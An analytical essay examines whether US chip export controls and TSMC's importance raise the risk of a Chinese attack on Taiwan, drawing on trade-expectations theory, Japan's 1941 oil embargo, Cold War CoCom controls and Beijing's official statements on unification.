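An article from the Council on Foreign Relations about threats to destroy TSMC describes the fear that China would annex Taiwan, stop chip exports to the United States and use the chips to speed up its own military modernisation. China could do the last of these only if the fabs still worked. Hsu (2022) mentions the worry that Beijing might see TSMC as a reason in itself to take the island, but responds by citing Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, who said that a war would destroy the fabs or leave them inoperable. If Liu is right and Beijing knows it, China would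 have little to gain from capturing them.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and took over TSMC's fabs. The takeover significantly set back American and other Western AI companies. In some cases, China also ended up with more compute, if it could restart production.

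Players in the games find it easy to imagine China attacking Taiwan to seize its chip fabs, but this is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. Compute matters so much in Intelligence Rising that its organisers built a separate mechanism to model it, so players have good reason to go after the fabs. China's leaders would have to weigh compute against everything else they could lose in a war.

China might also try to get the fabs without fighting for them. Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese military action around Taiwan cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Buyers with a line of credit from China Investment Corporation, a state fund, then make a private offer for 51% of the company. Beijing will protect air and sea traffic to the island if TSMC and Taipei accept, but its "exercises" may go on for weeks or months if they refuse. At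 the lower valuation, the stake would cost $153 billion instead of $357 billion. Washington would have to decide whether to fire the first shot to prevent what looked like a takeover bid.

This would spare the fabs from bombing, but Washington could still cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC from American tools, as it has done to other advanced Chinese fabs. So although the export controls on chips make Taiwan's fabs more desirable to Beijing, it would get less use out of them if the controls on tools applied to them.

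### Taking the chips away from America

China could deny the United States TSMC's chips just by stopping the company's fabs. Thompson raised this possibility in Stratechery in 2022, and he was thinking of more than AI. He wrote that Intel was only three to five years behind TSMC at the leading edge, which gave the United States a partial substitute. It had much less capacity to replace the older chips that go into cars and appliances. In 2019 the American share of the market was 9% for chips above 45 nanometres and 6% for those between 28 and 45. China's shares that year were 23% and 19%, and Thompson thought they had since risen to over 35% and nearly 30%. The more of these chips China could make, the better placed it would be if TSMC's production were lost.

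His later articles focus on AI. In February 2025 he argued in Stratechery that China had held back from attacking partly because its military and industrial position improved every year, so waiting made sense. If the United States developed AI that mattered in war and China could not, waiting would in his view become more dangerous than attacking, particularly while that AI still depended on chips from Taiwan.

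Thompson restated this argument in January 2026 in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. He was replying to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson wrote that the United States was militarily dominant while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and that perhaps Amodei wanted the same for AI. But American AI, he argued, depends on factories that Chinese missiles can easily destroy. If only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC's factories, which it could do without invading.

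If Thompson is right, the denial motive grows as the controls succeed. But his 2022 and 2026 arguments are hard to reconcile. In 2022 he thought China would have more reason to strike as its own chipmaking improved, because it would then be better off than America without TSMC. In 2026 he thought China had reason to strike because it had fallen hopelessly behind. Beijing is unlikely to have its best opportunity and its greatest fear in the same year, since the first depends on a strong Chinese chip industry and the second on a weak one.

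In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare, the Washington-based China analysts Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write that America's lead in AI is narrow and rests largely on its access to Taiwanese chips. TSMC's American fabs will eventually reduce that dependence, but the analysts doubt that the United States can achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. Until then, an attack would slow American AI considerably and give China a chance to catch up or overtake. An attack would achieve much less afterwards, so a Chinese leader who wanted to set back American AI this way would have a reason to act sooner.

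Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that several political dates fall in the same period. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. Despite the order to be ready, American intelligence agencies saw no plan for a 2027 invasion. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics will remain the most important factor in Beijing's decision, and they list reasons for Xi to hold back, including a fragile economy and doubts about whether his forces are ready.

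TSMC can't shift production to America quickly, even with its enlarged plans there. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, according to Stratechery. Each new American fab gives Beijing less reason to destroy Taiwan's chip industry, although it may also give Washington less reason to defend it.

In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme while it still had the chance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite this precedent in *Superintelligence Strategy* and expect states to treat a rival's bid for AI dominance the same way, sabotaging it before it succeeds. The covert methods they list include using insiders to tamper with chip fabs, so an attempt to deny America its chips might not begin with missiles or even look like an attack.

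### How the mechanisms add up

A simple formula makes it easier to see how the mechanisms combine. Suppose China attacks if

p(V + G) + D − C − T > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is the political value of Taiwan to Beijing, and G is the value of the captured fabs. D is the gain from cutting off a rival, T is the value of the Taiwanese chips China would lose, and C covers all the other costs of war. China gets Taiwan and its fabs only if the attack succeeds, so p multiplies V and G. It does not multiply D or T, because the fabs would probably stop even if the attack failed. The numbers below are invented, and p is 0.5 throughout.

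| Case | p(V + G) | D | C | T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls (V = 100) | 50 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −30 |
| Controls cut T to 5 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 5 | −15 |
| The same, with D = 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 5 | −5 |
| The same, with G = 10 as well | 55 | 10 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| No controls, but V = 140 | 70 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −10 |

Each mechanism brings China closer to attacking, but in this example it takes all three to bring the sum to zero, where attacking and holding back look equally good. The last row leaves out the controls and raises V from 100 to 140, perhaps because Taiwan moves towards formal independence. This adds 20 to the sum, more than the 15 the controls add by cutting T. With V at 100, a rise in the chance of success from 50% to 65% would add 15, as much as the cut in T.

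The example's assumptions favor critics of the controls. T falls by three-quarters, although China still buys many chips from Taiwan. The table also includes D only after the controls, but American companies would depend on TSMC even if Chinese companies could buy the same chips, so China would still have something to cut off. Only the part of D that comes from keeping China behind should be attributed to the controls. Finally, G is set at 10 on the assumption that captured fabs would run. If Beijing thought there was only a one-in-five chance of that, G would be 2 and the sum would reach only −4.

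So a modest change in what China stands to lose can change the decision only if Beijing is already close to attacking. We can't learn from invented numbers whether it is. The real sum might be −5 or −500, and China's leaders may not reason this way at all. The formula also compares attacking today with never attacking, but Beijing can always attack later.

### Would Beijing go to war to slow American AI?

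The denial motive requires Chinese leaders to believe that AI will be decisive, and soon. Otherwise a few years' delay to American AI would not be worth a war. The newsletter Import AI says the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It was discussing *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper. The newsletter also points out that this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may also convince them that it is worth fighting over.

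There is little public sign that Beijing holds this belief. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent, and say China may be betting that the excitement is overblown. It appears to be concentrating on practical uses such as robotics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise finds that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that rapid progress in American laboratories, continued export controls and heated rhetoric could make Beijing reconsider. Trump has already used such rhetoric, proclaiming that whoever wins AI wins.

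Even a leader convinced by this argument would have to attack at the right time. An attack on Taiwan would stop the supply of new accelerators, but those already in American data centres would keep running, so it would probably come too late to stop a decisive breakthrough that was only months away. If the breakthrough were 15 years away, the United States would have time to build fabs elsewhere. An attack makes most sense if the breakthrough is a few years away, and Beijing would have to know that. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

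The same researcher argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That objection is much weaker for Taiwan, where a small number of fabs are near the Chinese coast and outside American territory. If Beijing wanted to slow American AI by force, Taiwan would be the easiest place to do it. But Beijing would still have to expect an attack to hurt American AI more than its own. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an internet forum, says this is unclear because China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan.

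Beijing might also do better to wait. Take the row of the table where the sum is zero, and suppose China holds off for five years. American fabs mature, so D disappears, but China's military build-up raises its chance of success from 50% to 60%. The sum is then 1, slightly better than attacking at once, even though the window has closed. If American military AI instead improves enough over those five years to cut China's chance of success to 40%, the sum drops to −21, and a leader who expected this would have a strong reason to attack early. The window that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe therefore matters less than whose military position improves with time, the question Thompson raises. China also has milder ways to pressure American industry in the meantime, such as the restrictions it has already placed on exports of rare earth metals and magnets.

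An attack on Taiwan could lead to nuclear war, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training an AI model. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they allow that a state might take the same risk if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, even if neither side had set out to start one over chips.

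How desperate China would be also depends on whether advanced AI could neutralise its nuclear weapons, for example by finding hidden missile launchers or making missile defence nearly perfect. Specialists disagree about this, and it is a main subject of Perry World House and RAND's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. If Beijing agrees with him, it would expect to be able to deter an American attack even if it fell well behind in AI, and it would have much less reason to risk a nuclear war over Taiwan's fabs.

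## Have states gone to war because they were cut off from vital goods?

People who fear that chip controls could lead to war often point to Japan, which attacked the United States and seized South-East Asia's oilfields within months of losing its American oil. Chips are often compared to oil. In 2020 the entrepreneur Steve Blank, quoted by Defense Priorities, wrote that controlling advanced chipmaking in this century might be like controlling the oil supply in the last. But the Soviet Union went without the West's best computers for most of the Cold War and never attacked anyone to get them. Which precedent fits Taiwan better depends on how urgently China needs the chips, whether it could get them by conquest, and what it could use instead.

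### Dependence and expectations

In 1748 Montesquieu argued that trade discourages war because it gives countries more to lose by fighting. *Conflicts and the New Scramble for African Resources* (2024) summarises a 2008 finding by Martin and colleagues that two countries are less likely to fight each other if they trade a lot together. Trade with the world as a whole made war between them more likely, because a country with many trading partners depends less on any one of them.

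Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks the risk of war depends on whether leaders expect trade to last, as well as on how much their countries trade. Trade makes a country richer and eventually stronger militarily, but also vulnerable to embargoes. According to his trade expectations theory, leaders who expect trade to last will accept this vulnerability and avoid provoking their suppliers. If they expect to lose the trade, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may fight to secure what they need while they still can.

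An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a country gains 10 a year from importing some vital good. If the imports stopped, it would be worse off by 5 a year than if it had never traded, because it has let its own producers close. If q is the chance that the trade continues, its expected value is

10q − 5(1 − q)

This is 8.5 if q is 0.9 and −2 if q is 0.2, even though the country imports the same amount today in both cases. A country only a fifth as dependent would get 1.7 and −0.4, so it has less reason to behave well when prospects are good or to panic when they are bad.

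Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, also applies the theory to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The European Union bought about 40% of its natural gas from Russia, which gave Vladimir Putin confidence that the EU would not resist strongly. But huge gas deposits discovered in eastern Ukraine in 2010 threatened this leverage, because Ukraine could eventually have stopped buying Russian gas and sold its own to Europe. Copeland thinks this threat reinforced Putin's political motives for invading.

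The Russian example also shows why the theory is hard to test. Russia worried that other countries would stop depending on it, though nobody had cut it off from anything it needed. If lost imports, lost customers and lost leverage all count, a historian can probably find some worsening expectation before almost any war. A fair test would also have to include countries that did not attack even though their expectations collapsed.

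### Copeland's warning about Taiwan

Copeland wrote that article in August 2022, about six weeks before the October controls. Earlier that month, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and China had responded with missile launches and large military exercises. Its economic response was much milder. China mostly restricted Taiwanese farm products and did not restrict chips, which Copeland attributed to China's reliance on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-tech chips.

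He thought this restraint could become a reason to attack. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington was about to cut off their access to Taiwanese chips, they might decide to take the island at once to avoid long-term decline, as Japan had gone to war after the American oil embargo. He recommended assuring Beijing that it would keep getting the chips, though not the Dutch machines needed to make them. Thompson would also allow China the chips but not the machines.

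Washington soon cut off the best AI chips anyway, and more than four years later China has not attacked. This is only slight evidence against a strong version of Copeland's warning, because China still buys most other kinds of chip from Taiwan, and Trump's decision on the H200 gave it some reason to expect better access in future. Copeland also wrote only that Beijing "might" attack, and he gave two reasons it might not: an attack would bring sanctions and could accidentally destroy the fabs.

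He assumed that China could not catch up with the United States without continued access to Taiwanese chips. Chinese companies have since made real progress in AI with stockpiled, smuggled, rented and domestically made hardware, so Beijing has less reason to think that losing TSMC would mean permanent decline.

### How Japan ran short of oil

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1940 the United States began requiring licences for exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap metal. In September Japanese troops entered northern French Indochina, and the United States stopped selling Japan scrap iron and steel.

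President Franklin Roosevelt let exports of ordinary oil to Japan continue because he expected an embargo to lead Japan to invade the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, which had the nearest large oilfields. Japanese envoys spent months in Batavia, the colony's capital, trying to buy more oil, but the Dutch offered only part of what the envoys wanted.

In July 1941 Japan moved into southern Indochina, which brought its forces closer to Malaya and the oilfields. Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch followed. Japan now needed American permission to spend its dollars, though the order did not formally ban oil sales. Roosevelt seems to have expected officials to allow some purchases. In *Going to War with Japan* (1985), the historian Jonathan Utley describes how officials, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, turned the freeze into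 a complete embargo by never releasing the money.

Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of Japan's naval staff, told the emperor at the end of July that the country's oil would last about two years, or a year and a half if it went to war. Every month of negotiation used up fuel the navy would need in a war. On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to complete their preparations for war by late October, and to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October.

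Japan's leaders let that deadline pass and made further offers in November, including a partial withdrawal from Indochina in return for oil and other concessions. On 26 November the United States replied by calling for Japan to leave both Indochina and China. Japan's leaders made the final decision to go to war on 1 December. Six days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to stop the American fleet from interfering while it conquered South-East Asia.

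The Dutch wrecked many of the wells and refineries before they retreated, but Japan sent oil engineers in behind its troops, and by 1943 production had recovered to about three-quarters of its pre-war level. American submarines then sank so many tankers that Japan's oil imports fell sharply after 1943 and had practically ended by the spring of 1945, when Japan was trying to make aviation fuel from pine roots. Japan therefore had full use of the oil for only about two years, even though this is the standard example of a resource worth conquering.

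### Did the embargo cause the war?

Copeland holds American policy largely responsible for the Pacific War. He writes that Roosevelt's embargo pushed Japan into decline, and he draws the lesson that destroying a country's expectations of trade can lead to war. Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) also gives the American measures great weight but emphasises the financial freeze, which left Japan unable to pay for imports of any kind. The Japanese historian Chihiro Hosoya argued in 1968 that American sanctions had strengthened the hardliners they were supposed to deter.

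Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) begins with the years after the First World War, when Japanese army officers concluded from Germany's defeat that a country dependent on imports could not win a long war. They wanted a self-sufficient empire, and this ambition helped drive the conquest of Manchuria in 1931 and the war in China. But the fighting used so much foreign fuel and metal that Japan became more dependent on imports than before. On this account, the oil embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, and Tokyo could probably have had its oil back by giving up its conquests.

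Japan had other reasons to act in 1941. The United States had begun an enormous naval building programme the year before, and Japanese admirals knew that their fleet would soon be far weaker than the American one. Germany had defeated France and the Netherlands, which left their Asian colonies poorly defended.

These accounts can be reconciled. Japan already had its ambitions, but the embargo gave it a deadline for acting on them, because its oil was running out. That deadline may have made the difference between war and peace. Japan's leaders had been relying on a quick German victory, and two days before Pearl Harbor the Soviet army began the counter-offensive outside Moscow that ended the chance of one. If Japan had had enough oil to wait another six months, its leaders might have reconsidered.

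China's claim to Taiwan is likewise much older than the chip controls. The comparison would still hold if the controls made waiting to take the island worse for Beijing than going to war over it now.

### The Soviet bloc without Western computers

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from communist countries, and it lasted until 1994. Members agreed on lists of restricted products and needed one another's approval for important exceptions. Advanced computers were among the committee's main concerns.

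The Soviet Union responded to Western export controls by buying what it was allowed to, stealing some of the rest, and copying Western designs. In the late 1960s its planners chose to base a new family of computers on IBM's System/360, an American design that was already several years old. Soviet computing still lagged badly. By 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, was warning publicly that electronics were transforming conventional war. So at least one very senior officer thought the Soviet Union was behind in a technology that could decide wars, but Moscow did not attack Western Europe or Japan to get it.

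China was subject to these controls too, and from 1950 to 1971 the United States also embargoed nearly all trade with it. China shelled islands held by Taiwan during those years, but it can't have hoped to gain the technology it was denied, because Taiwan didn't have it.

CoCom is good evidence that a nuclear power can fall behind in an important technology for decades without starting a war over it. But the Soviet Union had never relied on Western computers the way Japan relied on American oil, so trade expectations theory would not predict a desperate reaction. The best factories were also in the United States or in countries it had promised to defend, and attacking them would have risked nuclear war. The United States has made no such promise to Taiwan, and Beijing considers the island its own territory.

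The Soviet case may even give Copeland some support. In a *Security Studies* article, he argued that hopes of more trade with the West helped make Soviet leaders more cooperative during the détente of the early 1970s and again under Mikhail Gorbachev. If he is right, controls can be useful in bargaining as long as the other side believes that better behaviour would get them lifted.

### Is running short of chips like running short of oil?

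Japan's oil shortage was urgent because ships and aircraft burn fuel, and the navy could not fight without it. Chips are not used up this way. An accelerator can run for years, so if China stopped receiving them tomorrow, its data centres would keep operating and its forces could still use their existing weapons. China would fall behind gradually, without a deadline like the one Nagano gave the emperor.

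Copeland thinks leaders fear decline relative to their rivals as well as absolute decline, so a government that expected AI to be decisive soon could still see falling behind as urgent. But Beijing has given little public sign that it expects this.

China also has better substitutes than Japan had. Japan produced little oil at home, and its programme to make synthetic fuel from coal fell far short of its targets. Chinese foundries already make usable accelerators, though too few and not the best. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) puts China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 15%, against 74% for the United States, but notes that the Federal Reserve has described such data as uncertain. It also cites assessments that China will not have its own working EUV machine before 2030.

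The gap is large, but Japan had a reason to fight soon because its reserves shrank every month, whereas China's improving chipmaking is a reason to wait, at least as far as supply is concerned.

China has also behaved differently from Japan, which was still asking for American oil in November 1941. Beijing has kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington approved, and a government desperate enough for chips to go to war would probably let them in. Beijing could be refusing them to get used to doing without American supplies, which would make a later war easier to bear, but this suggests that it is patient rather than facing a deadline.

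### Does it pay to conquer modern industry?

An invader can use an oilfield if it can repair the wells and protect the tankers, but to run a modern factory it also needs skilled staff and a constant supply of parts. Some political scientists once thought this meant that conquering an industrial country could no longer be profitable.

Peter Liberman challenged that view in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He studied occupations including Nazi Germany's in Western Europe, Japan's in its Asian colonies and the Soviet Union's in Eastern Europe. He found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from industrial economies. People resisted less than one might expect, because they needed wages and food and the occupier controlled the police. Modern industry could make conquest more profitable, since there was more wealth to take and modern communications made the population easier to control.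 But he found that France gained much less from occupying Germany's Ruhr region in 1923, where workers and officials refused to cooperate.

In *Producing Security* (2005), Stephen Brooks accepted that conquest had often been profitable in the past but argued that globalisation had reduced the gains from conquering the most advanced economies. Companies now spread production across many countries, so an invader captures only part of the supply chain. Foreign investors can stay away, and an occupation is likely to stifle the innovation that makes such an economy valuable.

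Liberman's evidence is a reason not to assume that TSMC's engineers would refuse to work for an occupier. But the factories Germany captured in the 1940s could mostly run on coal, steel and parts from territory it controlled. Even a fully staffed chip fab depends on machines, software and chemicals from abroad. McCallion argues that China could not resume production after an invasion because the United States and its allies would cut off these supplies.

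This dependence is central to Pham and Scholten's theory. They argue that if TSMC could make leading-edge chips with only Taiwanese inputs, its fabs would be a reason for China to invade. In their view, China is deterred because several foreign companies each supply something that nobody else can. They call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. They contrast it with oil, which they think an invader can capture along with the territory, though Japan's lost tankers suggest that capturing oil fields does not guarantee use of the oil.

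The fabs' dependence on foreign suppliers is a good argument against attacking Taiwan to gain them, but not against attacking to deny their output to the United States. If anything, it would make denial easier, because the fabs would stop sooner. It also would not stop a government that wanted Taiwan for political reasons and was prepared to lose the fabs. Russia relied on Western aircraft parts and electronics that it could not have hoped to gain by taking Ukraine, and it invaded anyway.

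### What the study behind the argument can show

Pham and Scholten's *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), published in the Review of International Political Economy, examines all international crises and whether they escalated, comparing ordinary trade with trade in goods produced across several countries. It also includes a case study of the chip industry's role in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. It concludes that international production chains, on the whole, promote peace.

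The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which means grouping cases by the combination of conditions present in each and looking for combinations that consistently go with a particular outcome. This is useful when causes work only in combination, but it doesn't estimate how much any one of them changes the probability of war. So the study can support the claim that these production chains make escalation less likely, but we can't infer from it whether they would cut the risk of a war over Taiwan by 50% or by 1%.

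Its evidence on chokepoints is also less direct than the article suggests. An early version, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), introduced the key variable as "internationally sourced inputs of traded goods". A product can have many foreign inputs that are all easy to replace. A shirt manufacturer that imports cotton, for example, can buy it from somewhere else. If trade in such products is associated with calmer crises, this does not show that a monopoly like ASML's deters an invasion.

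Using past crises also has problems. The data leave out pairs of countries that value their trade so much that they never let a dispute become a crisis, so the study could underestimate how much trade promotes peace. But countries with complex production chains also tend to be rich, and many are allies, which could make the study overestimate the effect. Few past crises probably involved a product whose production is as concentrated as that of leading-edge chips, so the conclusion about Taiwan rests mainly on the case study and the authors' reasoning.

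Pham and Scholten worry that both export controls and American efforts to bring chipmaking home will weaken this deterrent. They acknowledge that their case depends on the risk of war extending over both the short and long term. If the risk is mostly in the next few years, a technological lead now could be worth more than a deterrent that lasts for decades.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) models how economic ties affect bargaining before a war. In the model, rivals negotiate to avoid fighting, and the economic losses they would suffer in a war affect both the chance that talks fail and the concessions they make to prevent war. So a country that depends heavily on trade may avoid war by making concessions.

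In ESSEC's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest*, Besancenot and Vranceanu model two superpowers with closely linked economies that are in dispute over a territory. The aggressor may bet that the defender will accept a bad compromise to avoid the economic damage of a war. Reducing trade in advance can deter the aggressor because the defender then has less to lose by resisting.

If this holds for Taiwan, building chip factories in America could make the United States more willing to stand up to China, the opposite of what Pham and Scholten fear. That would follow if the United States has strong reasons besides chips to defend the island and is held back mainly by fear of the economic damage.

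## How much do chips figure in Beijing's motives towards Taiwan?

Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before it made chips, and they rarely mention chips when they explain why. Chips are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for an attack. But they might still affect when and how China attacked, since those decisions can depend on more than why it wants Taiwan.

### What reasons does Beijing give?

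China's Anti-Secession Law, which its legislature passed in March 2005, is the closest thing to an official statement of when China would use force. Taiwan's then president, Chen Shui-bian, had said there was one country on each side of the strait, and Beijing wanted to stop him from going further. According to the translation in *Anti-Secession Law* (2005), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the law's purposes include opposing Taiwanese independence, promoting peaceful unification and preserving China's sovereignty and territory. Article 3 traces the dispute to the Chinese civil war of the 1940s.

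Article 8 of the Anti-Secession Law provides for "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major incidents occur that would lead to it, or if the possibility of peaceful unification is completely exhausted. None of these cases concerns chips. The law mentions trade only as something for the state to encourage, because closer ties would help keep the peace. But the third case is so vague that it rules out very little. China's cabinet and its top military body decide whether to use force, and a leader who wanted to attack for some other reason could tell them that peaceful unification had become impossible.

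In August 2022, a week after Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei, the Chinese government published a white paper on Taiwan (available on the Chinese Consulate General in Penang's *Development of China* page). Its main theme is "national rejuvenation", the recovery of China's strength and standing after a century of foreign invasions. Japan took Taiwan in 1895 and ruled it for 50 years, and the white paper presents the island's continued separation as a wound left by that period. It also accuses the United States of using Taiwan to contain China.

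The white paper never mentions chips. It comes closest when it promises that Taiwan's economy would enjoy "steadier and smoother industrial and supply chains" after unification and assures other countries that their economic interests on the island would be safe. Its complaint about containment could in principle cover efforts to deny China chips, particularly now that Taiwan plans to enforce export controls of its own, but the examples it gives are arms sales, official visits and bills in Congress.

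According to the white paper, the Communist Party has wanted to free Taiwan and reunite it with China since soon after the Party's founding in 1921. As evidence, it cites Mao Zedong's remark to the American journalist Nym Wales in May 1937 that victory over Japan would include the liberation of Taiwan. But a year earlier Mao had told Wales's husband, Edgar Snow, that the Communists would help Taiwan, like Korea, to win its independence. Still, the claim to Taiwan was well established by the time the Allies promised to return the island to China in the Cairo Declaration of 1943, four years before the first transistor was built.

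Xi Jinping uses much the same language. In a speech on 12 November 2026, he called resolving the Taiwan question an "unwavering historical mission" of the party and said unification would certainly happen. He did not mention force, according to *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026). A spokesperson for Taiwan's government said the wording had changed little.

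This silence about chips may not mean that Beijing is indifferent to them, because governments publish such texts to persuade people. Saying that it wanted TSMC would make what Beijing presents as a sacred national duty look like theft, and would frighten the company's customers. The 2005 law and the white paper also came out before the export controls of October 2022, so they can't show how Beijing reacted to those controls.

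Beijing's silence is still some evidence that chips are not a major motive, because governments that feel economically strangled tend to say so. In his proclamation of war in December 1941, Japan's emperor accused the country's enemies of cutting off trade and threatening its existence, although he did not mention any plan to take their oilfields. Beijing often complains about the chip controls, but it does so in statements about trade and technology and does not present them as a reason to take Taiwan.

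### Chips as a selling point

Chips appear in Beijing's recent attempts to make unification attractive to the Taiwanese. The Global Times article *Benefits of cross-Straits development and reunification* (Zhong, 2025) lists integrated circuits, precision machinery and biotechnology as leading Taiwanese industries that would complement the mainland's. "Zhong Taiwen" is apparently a pen name. The article seems to belong to a series that the Taiwan Affairs Office, the government body responsible for Taiwan policy, published in October 2025, according to China Daily's *Benefits of reunification envisioned* (2025). In April 2026 Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for the office, spoke more generally of combining China's huge market with Taiwan's strengths in science, technology and talent, Blanchard reported for Reuters.

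These statements show that Chinese officials know what Taiwan's chip industry is worth and would be glad to have it. But they present the industry, alongside cheaper consumer goods and better railways, as a reason for the Taiwanese to want unification, not as China's reason for wanting it. Officials also use TSMC to attack Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). A December 2024 Global Times article, reposted in *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries* (Xin 2024), reports another spokesperson's warning that the party was "selling out" Taiwan and would erode its industries' competitive edge. The headline accuses the DPP of using TSMC to court the United States.

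### "We must seize TSMC"

The Chinese statement that foreign writers quote most often is much blunter. On 30 May 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges in Beijing, spoke at a forum run by an institute of Renmin University. She said that if the West imposed sanctions on China as destructive as those on Russia, China must recover Taiwan and, as it rebuilt its supply chains, "must seize TSMC". She added that the company was hurrying to build six plants in the United States and that China must not let this succeed.

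The nationalist website Guancha posted the speech in early June. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Japan Times (2022), described Chen's comments as some of the most prominent so far to show how Beijing saw Taiwan's chip industry as a strategic asset. According to eeNews Europe, the state planning agency oversees her institute, which has government and private funding. So she was well connected, but she was not an official and would have had no part in a decision about war. Her remark is good evidence that people in Chinese policy circles discuss seizing TSMC, but not that Xi intends to.

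Bloomberg also thought it unclear how her scenario could arise, because the West had sanctioned Russia only after it invaded Ukraine. If China would face such sanctions only for attacking Taiwan, they could hardly be its reason for attacking. But China might also have faced sanctions for helping Russia. In March 2022 President Biden had warned Xi of consequences if China gave Russia material support. In the longer extracts translated in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, Chen calls for supporting Russia "openly, reasonably and by every possible means". She may have been thinking of sanctions over Ukraine that would come before any attack on Taiwan.

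Either way, the condition she set was far harsher than chip denial. The sanctions on Russia froze much of its central bank's foreign reserves and cut major banks off from the main international payments messaging system. The controls that Washington imposed on China four months after her speech did neither. They also don't affect her worry about TSMC's move to America. TSMC had announced only one American fab when she spoke and has since greatly expanded its plans, but China has not used force to stop the move.

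McCallion quotes Chen's remark as apparent support for the fear of a hostile takeover, but he still considers the fabs a "hollow prize" for an invader.

Other prominent Chinese scholars hope for peaceful reunification. Pekingnology's *Momentum for peaceful reunification across Taiwan Strait is growing* presents the view of Henry Huiyao Wang, who runs a think tank in Beijing, that economic cooperation and easier travel are benefits of integration already taking shape. Wang was not replying to Chen, and the number of scholars on each side would be weak evidence of Beijing's motives. A Chinese scholar can call for seizing TSMC without getting into trouble, but would take a much greater risk by arguing publicly that Taiwan was not worth a war.

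### The crises before Taiwan had chips to take

China's actions are harder to fake than its statements, and it attacked islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s, when Taiwan's main exports were sugar and rice rather than chips. In September 1954 Chinese artillery began shelling Kinmen, a few kilometres off the mainland coast, and early the next year Chinese troops captured the Yijiangshan islands further north. In August 1958 China shelled Kinmen again, much more heavily.

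Sacks, who doubts that chips deter Beijing, argues in CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that China would be just as determined to control Taiwan if the island were "a poor, agrarian society". Taiwan was such a society in the 1950s, when China twice attacked islands that Taiwan held. This is about the closest history comes to testing his claim, but the test is incomplete because China did not try to land on Taiwan itself and could not have done so against the American navy.

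The crisis of 1995 and 1996 was also political. The United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, where he had studied, and Beijing saw this as a step towards recognising Taiwan as a country. China fired missiles into the sea near the island in the summer of 1995, and again shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election in March 1996. TSMC was then less than ten years old and still behind the best American and Japanese chipmakers.

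Relations then improved while TSMC became more important. Ma Ying-jeou, Taiwan's president from 2008 to 2016, accepted a version of the idea that there is only one China. The two sides opened direct flights, shipping and mail, and Ma and Xi met in Singapore in 2015. TSMC had begun making the iPhone's main processor in 2014. Beijing broke off official contacts after Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP took office in 2016 and declined to endorse its one-China formula.

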